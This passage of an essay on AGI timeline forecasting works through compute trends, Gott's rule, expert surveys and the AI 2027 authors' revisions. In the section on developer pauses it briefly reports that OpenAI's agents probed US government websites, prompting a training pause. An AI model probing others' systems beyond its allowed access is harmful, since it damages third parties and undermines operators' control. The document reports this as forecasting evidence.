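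| Compute requirement halves every | Efficiency gain in five years | Grok 4 in terms of 2020 methods (FLOP) | Chance for the next order, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (a slow rate, like Cotra's) | 3-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 5.3% |
| 14 months | 20-fold | 10^28 | 5.6% |
| 8 months | 180-fold | 9 × 10^28 | 5.9% |
| 5 months | 4,100-fold | 2 × 10^30 | 6.4% |

The chance that AGI arrives within the next order of magnitude of compute barely depends on how fast compute grows, but faster growth makes that order of magnitude take much less time. Physical compute alone grew by about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which gives about a 3% chance of AGI in the next year. Adding algorithms that halve the compute requirement every eight months brings growth to about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year and the chance to about 6%. Counting calendar years gave 1/370, or 0.3%.

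A yearly chance of 6% can't just be extended to 2036, because ten more years of growth at the same speed would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by nearly three million. Even if the price of compute fell a hundredfold, spending would have to rise almost 30,000-fold. All the doubts about the upper limit also apply to the 6% figure. But the figure shows that someone who believes compute drives progress can accept that every attempt since 1956 has failed and still think AGI is fairly likely soon.

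If effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected, then researchers have also tried more of the amounts that might have been enough for AGI than she expected, and none of them was enough. Taken alone, this makes AGI look harder to build than it would if compute had grown more slowly over the same five years. Her dates look too late because researchers are reaching larger amounts so quickly, and because AI systems have improved so much, which is separate evidence.

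Effective compute is also only a partial remedy, because it depends on being able to equate any better method with a bigger training run at a known rate. Some discoveries can't be converted this way. Cotra allowed for breakthroughs that would take AGI from practically impossible to feasible in one step, and these can't be predicted from the average of past efficiency gains.

The LessWrong reply to Alexander attributes much of the speed-up in AI to a recent change in method, test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Developers can then improve results without a larger training run, so the size of the largest run reflects less of what they have tried. One commenter replies that this changes the overall trend very little, because heavy use of test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person. This objection is strong under Davidson's definition,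 which includes cost, though the price of computation may fall far enough for the objection to no longer hold.

### Which requirements the failures exclude

Because nobody has AGI in late 2026, we can be fairly confident that the largest amounts of compute used so far are not enough to produce it with the methods developers have already tried at that scale. We can be less confident about methods that developers have tried only in small models, or in one large run that may have gone wrong for other reasons, such as poor data.

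The absence of AGI so far doesn't rule out the same methods producing it with a hundred times more compute. If we spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute and don't allow for better algorithms, there is about a 10% chance that this increase would be enough.

It also doesn't rule out a better method that needs no more compute than developers already have, or even much less. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, every adult brain has reached general intelligence after about 10^24 FLOP of learning, though it starts with whatever evolution built into it. Failed runs at 500 times that amount are good evidence that current methods learn less efficiently than a brain does, but they give almost no evidence about how long it will take someone to find a method that closes the gap. Developers already have the computers to run such a method.

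## Whether the chance of AGI rises or falls as the wait goes on

The 2011 thread that applied the hope function to AI, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, opened with a poster who expected to give a takeoff within ten years a higher probability each decade, as technology improved. They wondered whether its continued absence would eventually make the estimate fall instead. Either is consistent with probability theory, because seventy years without AGI can make the remaining wait look longer or shorter, depending on what a person believes about the work that is left.

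### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) that a random observer can estimate how long something will last. Such an observer has no reason to think the present is a special time, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and its end. There is a one in four chance that it falls in the first quarter, in which case more than three times as much time lies ahead as behind. In general, the future is more than k times as long as the past if the present falls in the first 1/(1 + k) of the whole, so

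P(future wait > k × past wait) = 1/(1 + k)

If we count from the end of 1956, the absence of AGI will have lasted 70 years by the end of 2026. Ten more years is a seventh of that, so the chance that AGI stays absent beyond 2036 is 1/(1 + 1/7), or 7/8, which leaves a 12.5% chance that it arrives by then. The median remaining wait is another 70 years, and Gott's usual 95% range for its arrival runs from October 2028 to the year 4756. If AGI is still absent at the end of 2036, the chance that it arrives in the following ten years drops to 11% and the median remaining wait grows to 80 years.

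The Lindy effect is the same pattern in the lifetimes of technologies. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes it as a future life expectancy proportional to present age. This produces a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L^α. The chance that a 70-year absence lasts ten more years is then (70/80)^(α−1). Gott's rule is the case where α is 2. AGI has a 6% chance of arriving within those ten years if α is 1.5, and a 23% chance if α is 3.

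The absence of AGI might follow the Lindy effect because nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, and each year of failure makes it look harder. This differs from the case of old technologies, which may outlast new ones because they have proved useful.

The rule of succession works in the same way, so it gives nearly the same answer. After n years of failure, the chance of AGI arriving in the next k years is k/(n + 1 + k) under Laplace's version and k/(n + k) under Gott's rule. For the ten years from 2027, these are 10/81 and 10/80. With one virtual success, Davidson's formula is k/(N − 1 + n + k), which becomes Gott's rule when N is 1. That implies a first-trial probability of 100%, which is even less believable than Laplace's 50%. Davidson's own choice of N = 300 gives 2.6% for 2027 to 2036, which differs from Gott's 12.5% only because of what Davidson believed before the first failure.

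### What the rule leaves out

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves disputes how Gott uses the rule. He agrees that if we collect things of all ages that are still in progress, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But once we know a particular thing's age, its chance of lasting longer comes from the truncation formula, and depends on how probable we thought each lifetime was beforehand. Gott's rule follows only if those probabilities fall as one over the square of the lifetime. That choice is sensible only for someone who can't identify any timescale for the thing in question.

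Caves offered Gott a bet to make the point. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. The bet was $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that his 95% range held for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on a day in 1993, with one case still undecided. Caves's distinction explains why the rule can work for these leaders and fail for old dogs. The group included leaders at every stage of their time in office, whereas the dogs were so old that a long future was very unlikely.

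A closer parallel to AGI is a baseball team on a long losing streak. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas Caves gets 26% by assuming that every major-league club has the same chance each year. One win can't show which estimate was better, but Caves's reflects the fact that players and owners change, so failures in the 1920s are weak evidence about the current team. AI researchers have likewise changed their methods and computers several times since 1956.

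The choice of start date is also a serious problem. If we count from 2012, around when deep learning took off, the wait is 14 years and Gott's rule gives a 42% chance of AGI in the next ten. If we count from 5000 BC, the chance is 0.14%. People also take most interest in AGI when AI is improving quickly, so 2026 is not a random moment to ask. The 12.5% would be reasonable for someone who knew only that people had been trying for 70 years, but anyone reading about AI knows much more than that.

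### From an unknown distance to a known one

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, use a Pareto distribution to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off. The distribution suits this earlier event better than the arrival of AGI, because nobody knows the timescale until the event happens.

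They conclude that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed one with the same median. For example, if the median is 70 years away, Gott's rule gives the event a 12.5% chance of happening in the next ten years, while a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 0.1%. So a forecaster who thinks the yearly chance of AGI falls as the wait goes on can still give AGI a higher chance of arriving in the next few years than one who thinks it rises.

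Once researchers know how many breakthroughs remain, the chance of AGI arriving in the next year may rise with each year that passes without it. The gamma distribution in the 2011 thread describes this case, since it assumes that AGI needs several breakthroughs in a row. The yearly chance starts low and rises towards a constant, because as time passes it becomes more likely that only the last breakthrough is missing.

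The table compares this model with Gott's rule and with a constant yearly chance. The last column is for someone who thinks AGI takes five steps and initially considers averages of 10 and 30 years per step equally likely.

| Years without AGI | Gott's rule | Constant chance, average wait 50 years | Five steps of 10 years each | Five steps of either 10 or 30 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 14% | 7% |
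| 50 | 17% | 18% | 35% | 13% |
| 70 | 12.5% | 18% | 42% | 11% |
| 100 | 9% | 18% | 48% | 10% |

Each figure is the chance of AGI in the next ten years. Between the 20th and 70th years of waiting, the median remaining wait grows from 20 to 70 years under Gott's rule, stays at 35 years if the chance is constant, and shrinks from 28 to 12 years if AGI requires five successive steps averaging ten years each.

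In the last column, the estimate rises for about fifty years, as steps become more likely to be complete, and then falls, as the continued absence of AGI suggests that the steps are slow. It rises again much later, when even thirty-year steps should be nearly finished. To justify a rising estimate after 70 years, a forecaster therefore needs to know not only that AGI takes five steps but also roughly how long each step takes, based on evidence other than the wait itself.

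A genome-sequencing project can meet this standard. If the team knows the genome's length, it can measure how much it reads each month and work out when it will finish. AI researchers can measure many kinds of progress, but they haven't agreed on which measurements would amount to AGI. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes that Ord, an Oxford researcher, often sees in forecasts. They include extrapolating trends with no clear finish line and believing that the current benchmark is the last one. Astra's results fit the second warning, since it solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but still did poorly on other work.

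A list of the abilities AI still lacks could substitute for a finish line, but only if the list is complete. The 2011 thread includes a warning that researchers are almost guaranteed to discover more difficulties as they get closer to AI. If they discover a new obstacle for every one they overcome, the wait doesn't get shorter. Better evidence that the chance of AGI is rising would be a list written years in advance that kept shrinking, with no additions, while AI took over more of the jobs it supposedly couldn't do without the listed abilities.

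### Why the chance might peak around 2030

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case that the chance of AGI would peak temporarily. He had once been sceptical of forecasts that put most of their probability on the current decade, because they seemed to assume that our time was special. That objection is close to Gott's reasoning. Aschenbrenner changed his mind when he decided that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. A decade that covers more orders of magnitude then gets more of the probability. He expected this one to cover about ten, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade in the heyday of Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips.

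He gave three reasons why this speed could not last:

- Spending can rise from a million dollars per model to a cluster of computers costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but not much further. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year.
- Chipmakers have gained a lot by moving from general-purpose processors to chips specialised for AI and by using less precise numbers. They can do this only once.
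- AI companies are hiring so many of the most capable scientists and engineers that the research workforce can't keep growing at the same rate. He thought algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, and called this the most uncertain of the three.

Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI could be a long way off if this growth doesn't produce it within five to ten years. He allowed that people could reasonably disagree about the median date, but thought the single most likely year should fall late in this decade. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is narrower than Davidson's definition.

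Spending in 2026 supports the first of his reasons. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter's results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025. If that growth rate continued, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces. Electricity supply limits growth in a similar way. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If its power doubled every year, it would use about 15 gigawatts in 2030 and 240 in 2034, the latter being around half of average American electricity use.

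Growth might also slow sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for correct answers and has driven much of their recent progress in reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's results to estimate that 10,000 times more of this training typically improves a model as much as 100 times more computation while answering. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from very little, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. Later gains would then come mostly from longer and more expensive answers, which would make Davidson's cost condition harder to meet.

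A slowdown doesn't have to mean a very long wait. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that even if AI's share of the economy stops rising, better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about three each year, and better hardware by 1.4. Effective compute would then grow tenfold every 1.6 years, or 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, compared with about 1.1 in recent years. The yearly chance of AGI would fall by a little less than half.

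The weak point in this reply is the threefold gain from algorithms, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need people and compute. If that gain slowed to half its present rate, measured in orders of magnitude, total growth would be only 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, about a third of the recent rate.

Both sides of this exchange assume that the chance of AGI depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it depends instead on how many ideas researchers test each year, it might not fall after 2030. Even if the AI industry stopped expanding, there would still be more researchers and far more computers than today, and the researchers could keep testing ideas. I find the case for a slowdown in compute growth much stronger than the case for an equally large fall in the chance of AGI, because the second case also assumes that discoveries depend on compute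 growth.

### A median that jumps by fourteen years

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 3% chance each year afterwards, given that it has not already arrived. The chance of reaching the end of 2030 without AGI is 0.9^4, or 66%. Another nine years at 3% bring this down to 50%, so the median date is in 2039. But if 2030 ends without AGI, each remaining year has only a 3% chance, so it takes another 23 years to reach a 50% chance of AGI, and the median moves to 2053.

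| If AGI is absent at the end of | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 45% | 2039 |
| 2028 | 10% | 37% | 2046 |
| 2030 | 3% | 26% | 2053 |

Four years without AGI move the forecaster's median fourteen years later solely through truncation, which rules out arrival in those four years. This shift is consistent with the rule that the average of future beliefs should equal the present one, because that rule applies to probabilities, not to medians. The forecaster starts with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. There is a 34% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, which would raise that probability to 100%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the probability falls to 24%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two outcomes average 50%.

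The size of the jump depends heavily on the later yearly chance. If that chance fell only to 6%, roughly what the reply to Ord implies, the median would be 2035 today and would move to 2042 if 2030 passed without AGI.

Published estimates are roughly similar to the example's but use other definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at probably above 50%. The example gives 44%, and defines AGI as a system better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median was 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, though he couldn't rule it out within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date. Anyone who agrees should spread their probability over several versions of the example, including some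 with no peak.

They would then also learn from AGI not arriving by 2030. Suppose they put half their weight on the view that scaling up current methods will be enough, which gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and half on the view that it needs a new idea, which gives 8%. The overall chance is still 34%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the weight on scaling falls from 50% to 30%. Their estimate of the yearly chance after 2030 would fall both because growth had slowed and because they had lost confidence in scaling. A forecaster who has already lowered the post-2030 figure to 3% to allow for both should not lower it again when 2030 passes.

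### Years in which developers hold back

All of these calculations treat a year without AGI as a year in which people tried to build it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models, after the company's agents probed US government websites.

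A pause makes the absence of AGI weaker evidence because it lowers the chance of AGI on every hypothesis. In the example of Early and Late, a 2027 without AGI lowered the weight on Early from 36% to 34%. If every developer stopped work for half the year, both forecasters' chances of AGI in 2027 would roughly halve, and the weight would fall only to 35%. A worldwide pause lasting the whole year would leave it at 36%. The pauses of 2026 were much smaller. Two weeks is 4% of a year, and other companies kept working, so these pauses hardly change what we can infer from the absence of AGI that year.

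A longer pause would also change the forecast for later years. If all developers in the example stopped for the whole of 2028, and growth resumed in 2029 where it had left off, the fourth 10% year would be 2031 instead of 2030. If AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2030, the median would then be 2051 instead of 2053, because one of the 10% years would still be ahead. But chip factories and power stations might keep expanding during the pause, in which case some of the growth that made those years promising would be over before research resumed.

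The reason for a pause is also evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a company stops because it has run out of money, that is a reason to expect AGI later. OpenAI stopped because its agents were capable enough to cause trouble on other people's computers, which suggests that AI is advancing, even though the pause itself delays AGI.

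## How published forecasts have moved while AGI stayed absent

The continued absence of AGI can, by itself, only push its expected date later. Many forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier over the past decade, so they must have been responding to something else. We can already check the oldest forecasts against what happened.

### Predictions whose dates have passed

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its history of AI forecasts with Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that machines would pass his imitation test 30% of the time by 2000. GPT-4.5 far exceeded that rate, but not until 2025. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that, before the century ended, someone would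 build a machine far cleverer than any human. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later denied saying it.

A failed prediction is stronger evidence against a forecaster who was more confident. Suppose Simon was 90% sure. At that confidence, a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong 10% of the time, while a badly overconfident one might be wrong 70% of the time. If we initially thought Simon was equally likely to be either, the probability that he was well calibrated should now fall to 12.5%. Good's prediction also failed, but if he meant about 60%, a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong 40% of the time, and the same calculation gives a 36% probability that he was well calibrated.

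The failures also count against the methods behind the predictions. Simon had helped to write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and he expected the rest of human thought to follow. Anyone who argues from success at one kind of task to general ability has to explain why that inference is more reliable now than it was for Simon. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" (hard work and money) from "insight" (new ideas). People can predict fairly well how long grind will take, but can say little about when an insight will come. Many AI forecasts treat AGI as pure grind without showing that it needs no new ideas.

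Simon's mistake adds almost no evidence about AGI itself if we have already accounted for AGI's absence in 1985, because we would be counting the same evidence twice.

People also remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### What the database of predictions contains

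To find out whether the famous failures were typical, Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of them to one year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. Michie's survey therefore seems to count as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the well-known early forecasts combined.

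The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. There was less support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions where the predictor's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

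Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, and both authors agree. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, so Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

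The cluster is therefore real, but it comes mainly from AGI researchers and futurists. This doesn't necessarily mean that working on AGI distorts judgement, since people who expect AGI within their careers are more likely to work on it. Armstrong and Sotala's reason for distrusting all these dates still applies. Experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get none for decades.

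### Why "always twenty years away" can be consistent

In a review of timeline surveys, the funder Coefficient Giving cites a common complaint, recorded by Katja Grace, that people are biased towards predicting that AI is twenty years away. One proposed explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in time to matter.

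A forecaster who assumes a constant 3.4% chance of AGI each year will always give a median of twenty years, even without any bias. Each such forecast has an even chance of failing, so one failure doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. If the 3.4% were correct, the chance of seeing no AGI from 1956 to 2026 would be about 9%. That is a real problem for anyone who held that figure throughout, but it is much weaker evidence than the joke about AI always being twenty years away suggests. Someone who in 2006 first gave AGI an even chance of arriving within twenty years has had only one such forecast fail.

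Full forecasts would help to separate bias from a constant yearly chance. A forecaster who believes in the constant chance must also give AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving next year and a 25% chance of taking more than forty years, and readers can't check that from a single date.

### Expert surveys have moved earlier

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. This standard is somewhat stricter than Davidson's definition of AGI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median year in which respondents thought the chance of meeting it would reach 50%.

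| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2042, although AGI's absence alone should have moved it later. It would have moved to 2069 if they had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, or to 2065 if they had spread the chance evenly over the ninety years from 2016. Even the small change from 2061 to 2059 required some evidence for earlier AGI, because six years had passed without it.

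The dates are less trustworthy than the direction in which they have moved. When the 2024 survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, which is 56 years later than the answer about tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. But the answers about occupations have also moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a median of 2164 for 2022 and 2116 for 2023. Comparing answers to the same question across years should largely cancel out the effects of its wording.

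A change in who answered could also explain some of the movement. The latest survey invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and only about 10% replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. But the leading AI companies now publish less, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. That survey covered different groups of experts and used a different definition, but it shows that expert opinion hasn't moved steadily in one direction.

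The AI Impacts data were almost two years old when the group published them in September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. More than half also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey's sample is small, and its definition of AGI requires only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-educated person, so we can't use its results to extend the AI Impacts series.

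Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved the other way. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. If they had assumed a constant chance of arrival each month, the date would have moved by only the 11 months that had passed, so they had also become slightly more pessimistic. The question requires one system to pass several named tests, so the date may partly depend on when someone runs them all.

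### The AI 2027 authors change their minds twice

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast of early AGI. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has coding agents speeding up AI research in 2027, AI passing the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence following by early 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but earlier than the authors' medians by publication.

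Their later forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work, so it is the closest of the three to AGI in Davidson's sense.

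| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors think 2027 likely |
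| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Kokotajlo explained the move to later dates by writing that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

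The 65% average combines very different results. The blog Second Thoughts points out that AI sped up programmers by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. Much of the 65% comes from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, once at 80% of the predicted level, had since risen above it.

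AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. It estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019. These figures come from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. They had become unhappy with relying on METR's task lengths alone, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder.

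The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the original scenario. Lifland's new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

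### How progress can outweigh another year of waiting

Forecasters who moved their dates earlier had to see something that was more likely if AGI was close than if it was far off. Early and Late, the two forecasters from the earlier examples, show how this works.

The onlooker, who gives Early a 36% probability at the end of 2026, might watch for a result in 2027 such as an AI system completing a month-long research project without help. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the result has a 60% chance under Early and a 20% chance under Late. Seeing it would triple the odds of Early to Late, while another year without AGI would lower them by only 7%.

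| What the onlooker knows | Weight on Early | Median date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026: no AGI | 36% | Autumn 2035 |
| End of 2027: no AGI, with no information about the result | 34% | Spring 2036 |
| End of 2027: no AGI, but the result occurred | 61% | Early 2034 |
| End of 2027: no AGI, and the result did not occur | 21% | Autumn 2038 |

The favourable result brings the median forward by more than a year and a half, even though AGI is still absent. It would take another seven and a half years without AGI to cancel that one result's effect on the odds. Any result more than about 7% likelier under Early than under Late would outweigh the year without AGI. But the onlooker also has to count the evidence in the last row, where the absence of the research project lowers the odds of Early far more than the absence of AGI does.

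The forecast in the last row is also spread over more years. Discussing its own model, the AI Futures Project expects to become slightly more confident after a year that shortens its timelines, but it could become less certain after a year that lengthens them.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the November revision. Suppose one of the forecasters had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 20% chance of arriving between August 2026 and the end of 2027, evenly spread. Three months without one would lower this to about 17%. To reach 60%, the forecaster would need evidence about seven times as likely if such a system was coming by the end of 2027 as if it wasn't. METR's estimate might be that strong if progress has doubled in speed. It would be much weaker if the true speed-up were 1.3 times, because some forecasters already expected a speed-up in that range. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is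 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who writes a widely read blog on AI, says Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported. A surprise of that size can justify a large change of mind, but only if the acceleration was much less likely under the alternatives. Zvi thinks dates should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that anyone astonished by METR's report should have changed their mind months before, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. If he is right, a careful forecaster would already have made part of the change before the report and should have changed their forecast less in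 November.

### The same years, read two ways

Some sceptics expect no AGI by 2032 because they think it needs a method beyond language models, and doubt that any new method could go from its first papers to AGI in seven years. Their opponents point out that language models went from OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018 to solving olympiad problems seven years later, which would have sounded absurd at the start. The sceptics reply that language models were still not AGI after those seven years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

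Both are right about the history. Those seven years show that a little-known method can transform AI very quickly, but no method reached AGI during them. This record makes it hard to defend either a near-zero or a high probability that a new method will reach AGI in seven years.

People disagree in a similar way about the evidence from 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own.

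| Time the task would take a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At a 23% success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. But they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

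In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. This is a strong objection to reading dates for AGI straight off METR's chart, because Davidson's definition requires AI to do the work as well as a human, and few employers would keep someone who failed half the time.

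This objection is weaker against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is about how fast models are improving, not how often they succeed. AI could speed up research a great deal even if people still check everything it does. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Zvi notes that Anthropic also had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks removed from the published report. Outsiders therefore can't check part of the evidence that moved the AI 2027 authors most, and they should give it somewhat less weight than those authors do.

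### Predictions that have cost each side credibility

Of the predictions that have already come due, those made by people with short timelines have done worst. Simon's twenty-year forecast ran out in 1985, and in 2025 AI sped up programmers far less than *AI 2027* had predicted. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be tested soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but calls it unlikely to come true, and criticises the company for not setting out what should happen along the way. By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly thought AGI was still some years off.

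Kokotajlo's record is better than these failures suggest. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten judges largely correct. It lists three errors up to early 2025. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over humans at Diplomacy both came earlier than he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda he predicted failed to appear. The judgement isn't independent, since its writer, Scott Alexander, also helped to write AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Still, two of the three errors were events he expected too late, so he doesn't always expect AI developments too soon.

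Sceptics have made fewer predictions with dates, so they have had fewer chances to be wrong. In spring 2025 some of them cited leading models' near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of simple visual puzzles, as evidence that AGI would not arrive by 2030. Less than eighteen months later, Astra solved nearly all of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, with one harness and most of it with the other. The sceptics' forecast could still be right, but this argument for it is now much weaker. The pessimism of late 2025 was soon outdated too. In January 2026 the risk expert Malcolm Murray told The Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines because AI's performance was so uneven, but by April the AI 2027 team was shortening its timelines again.

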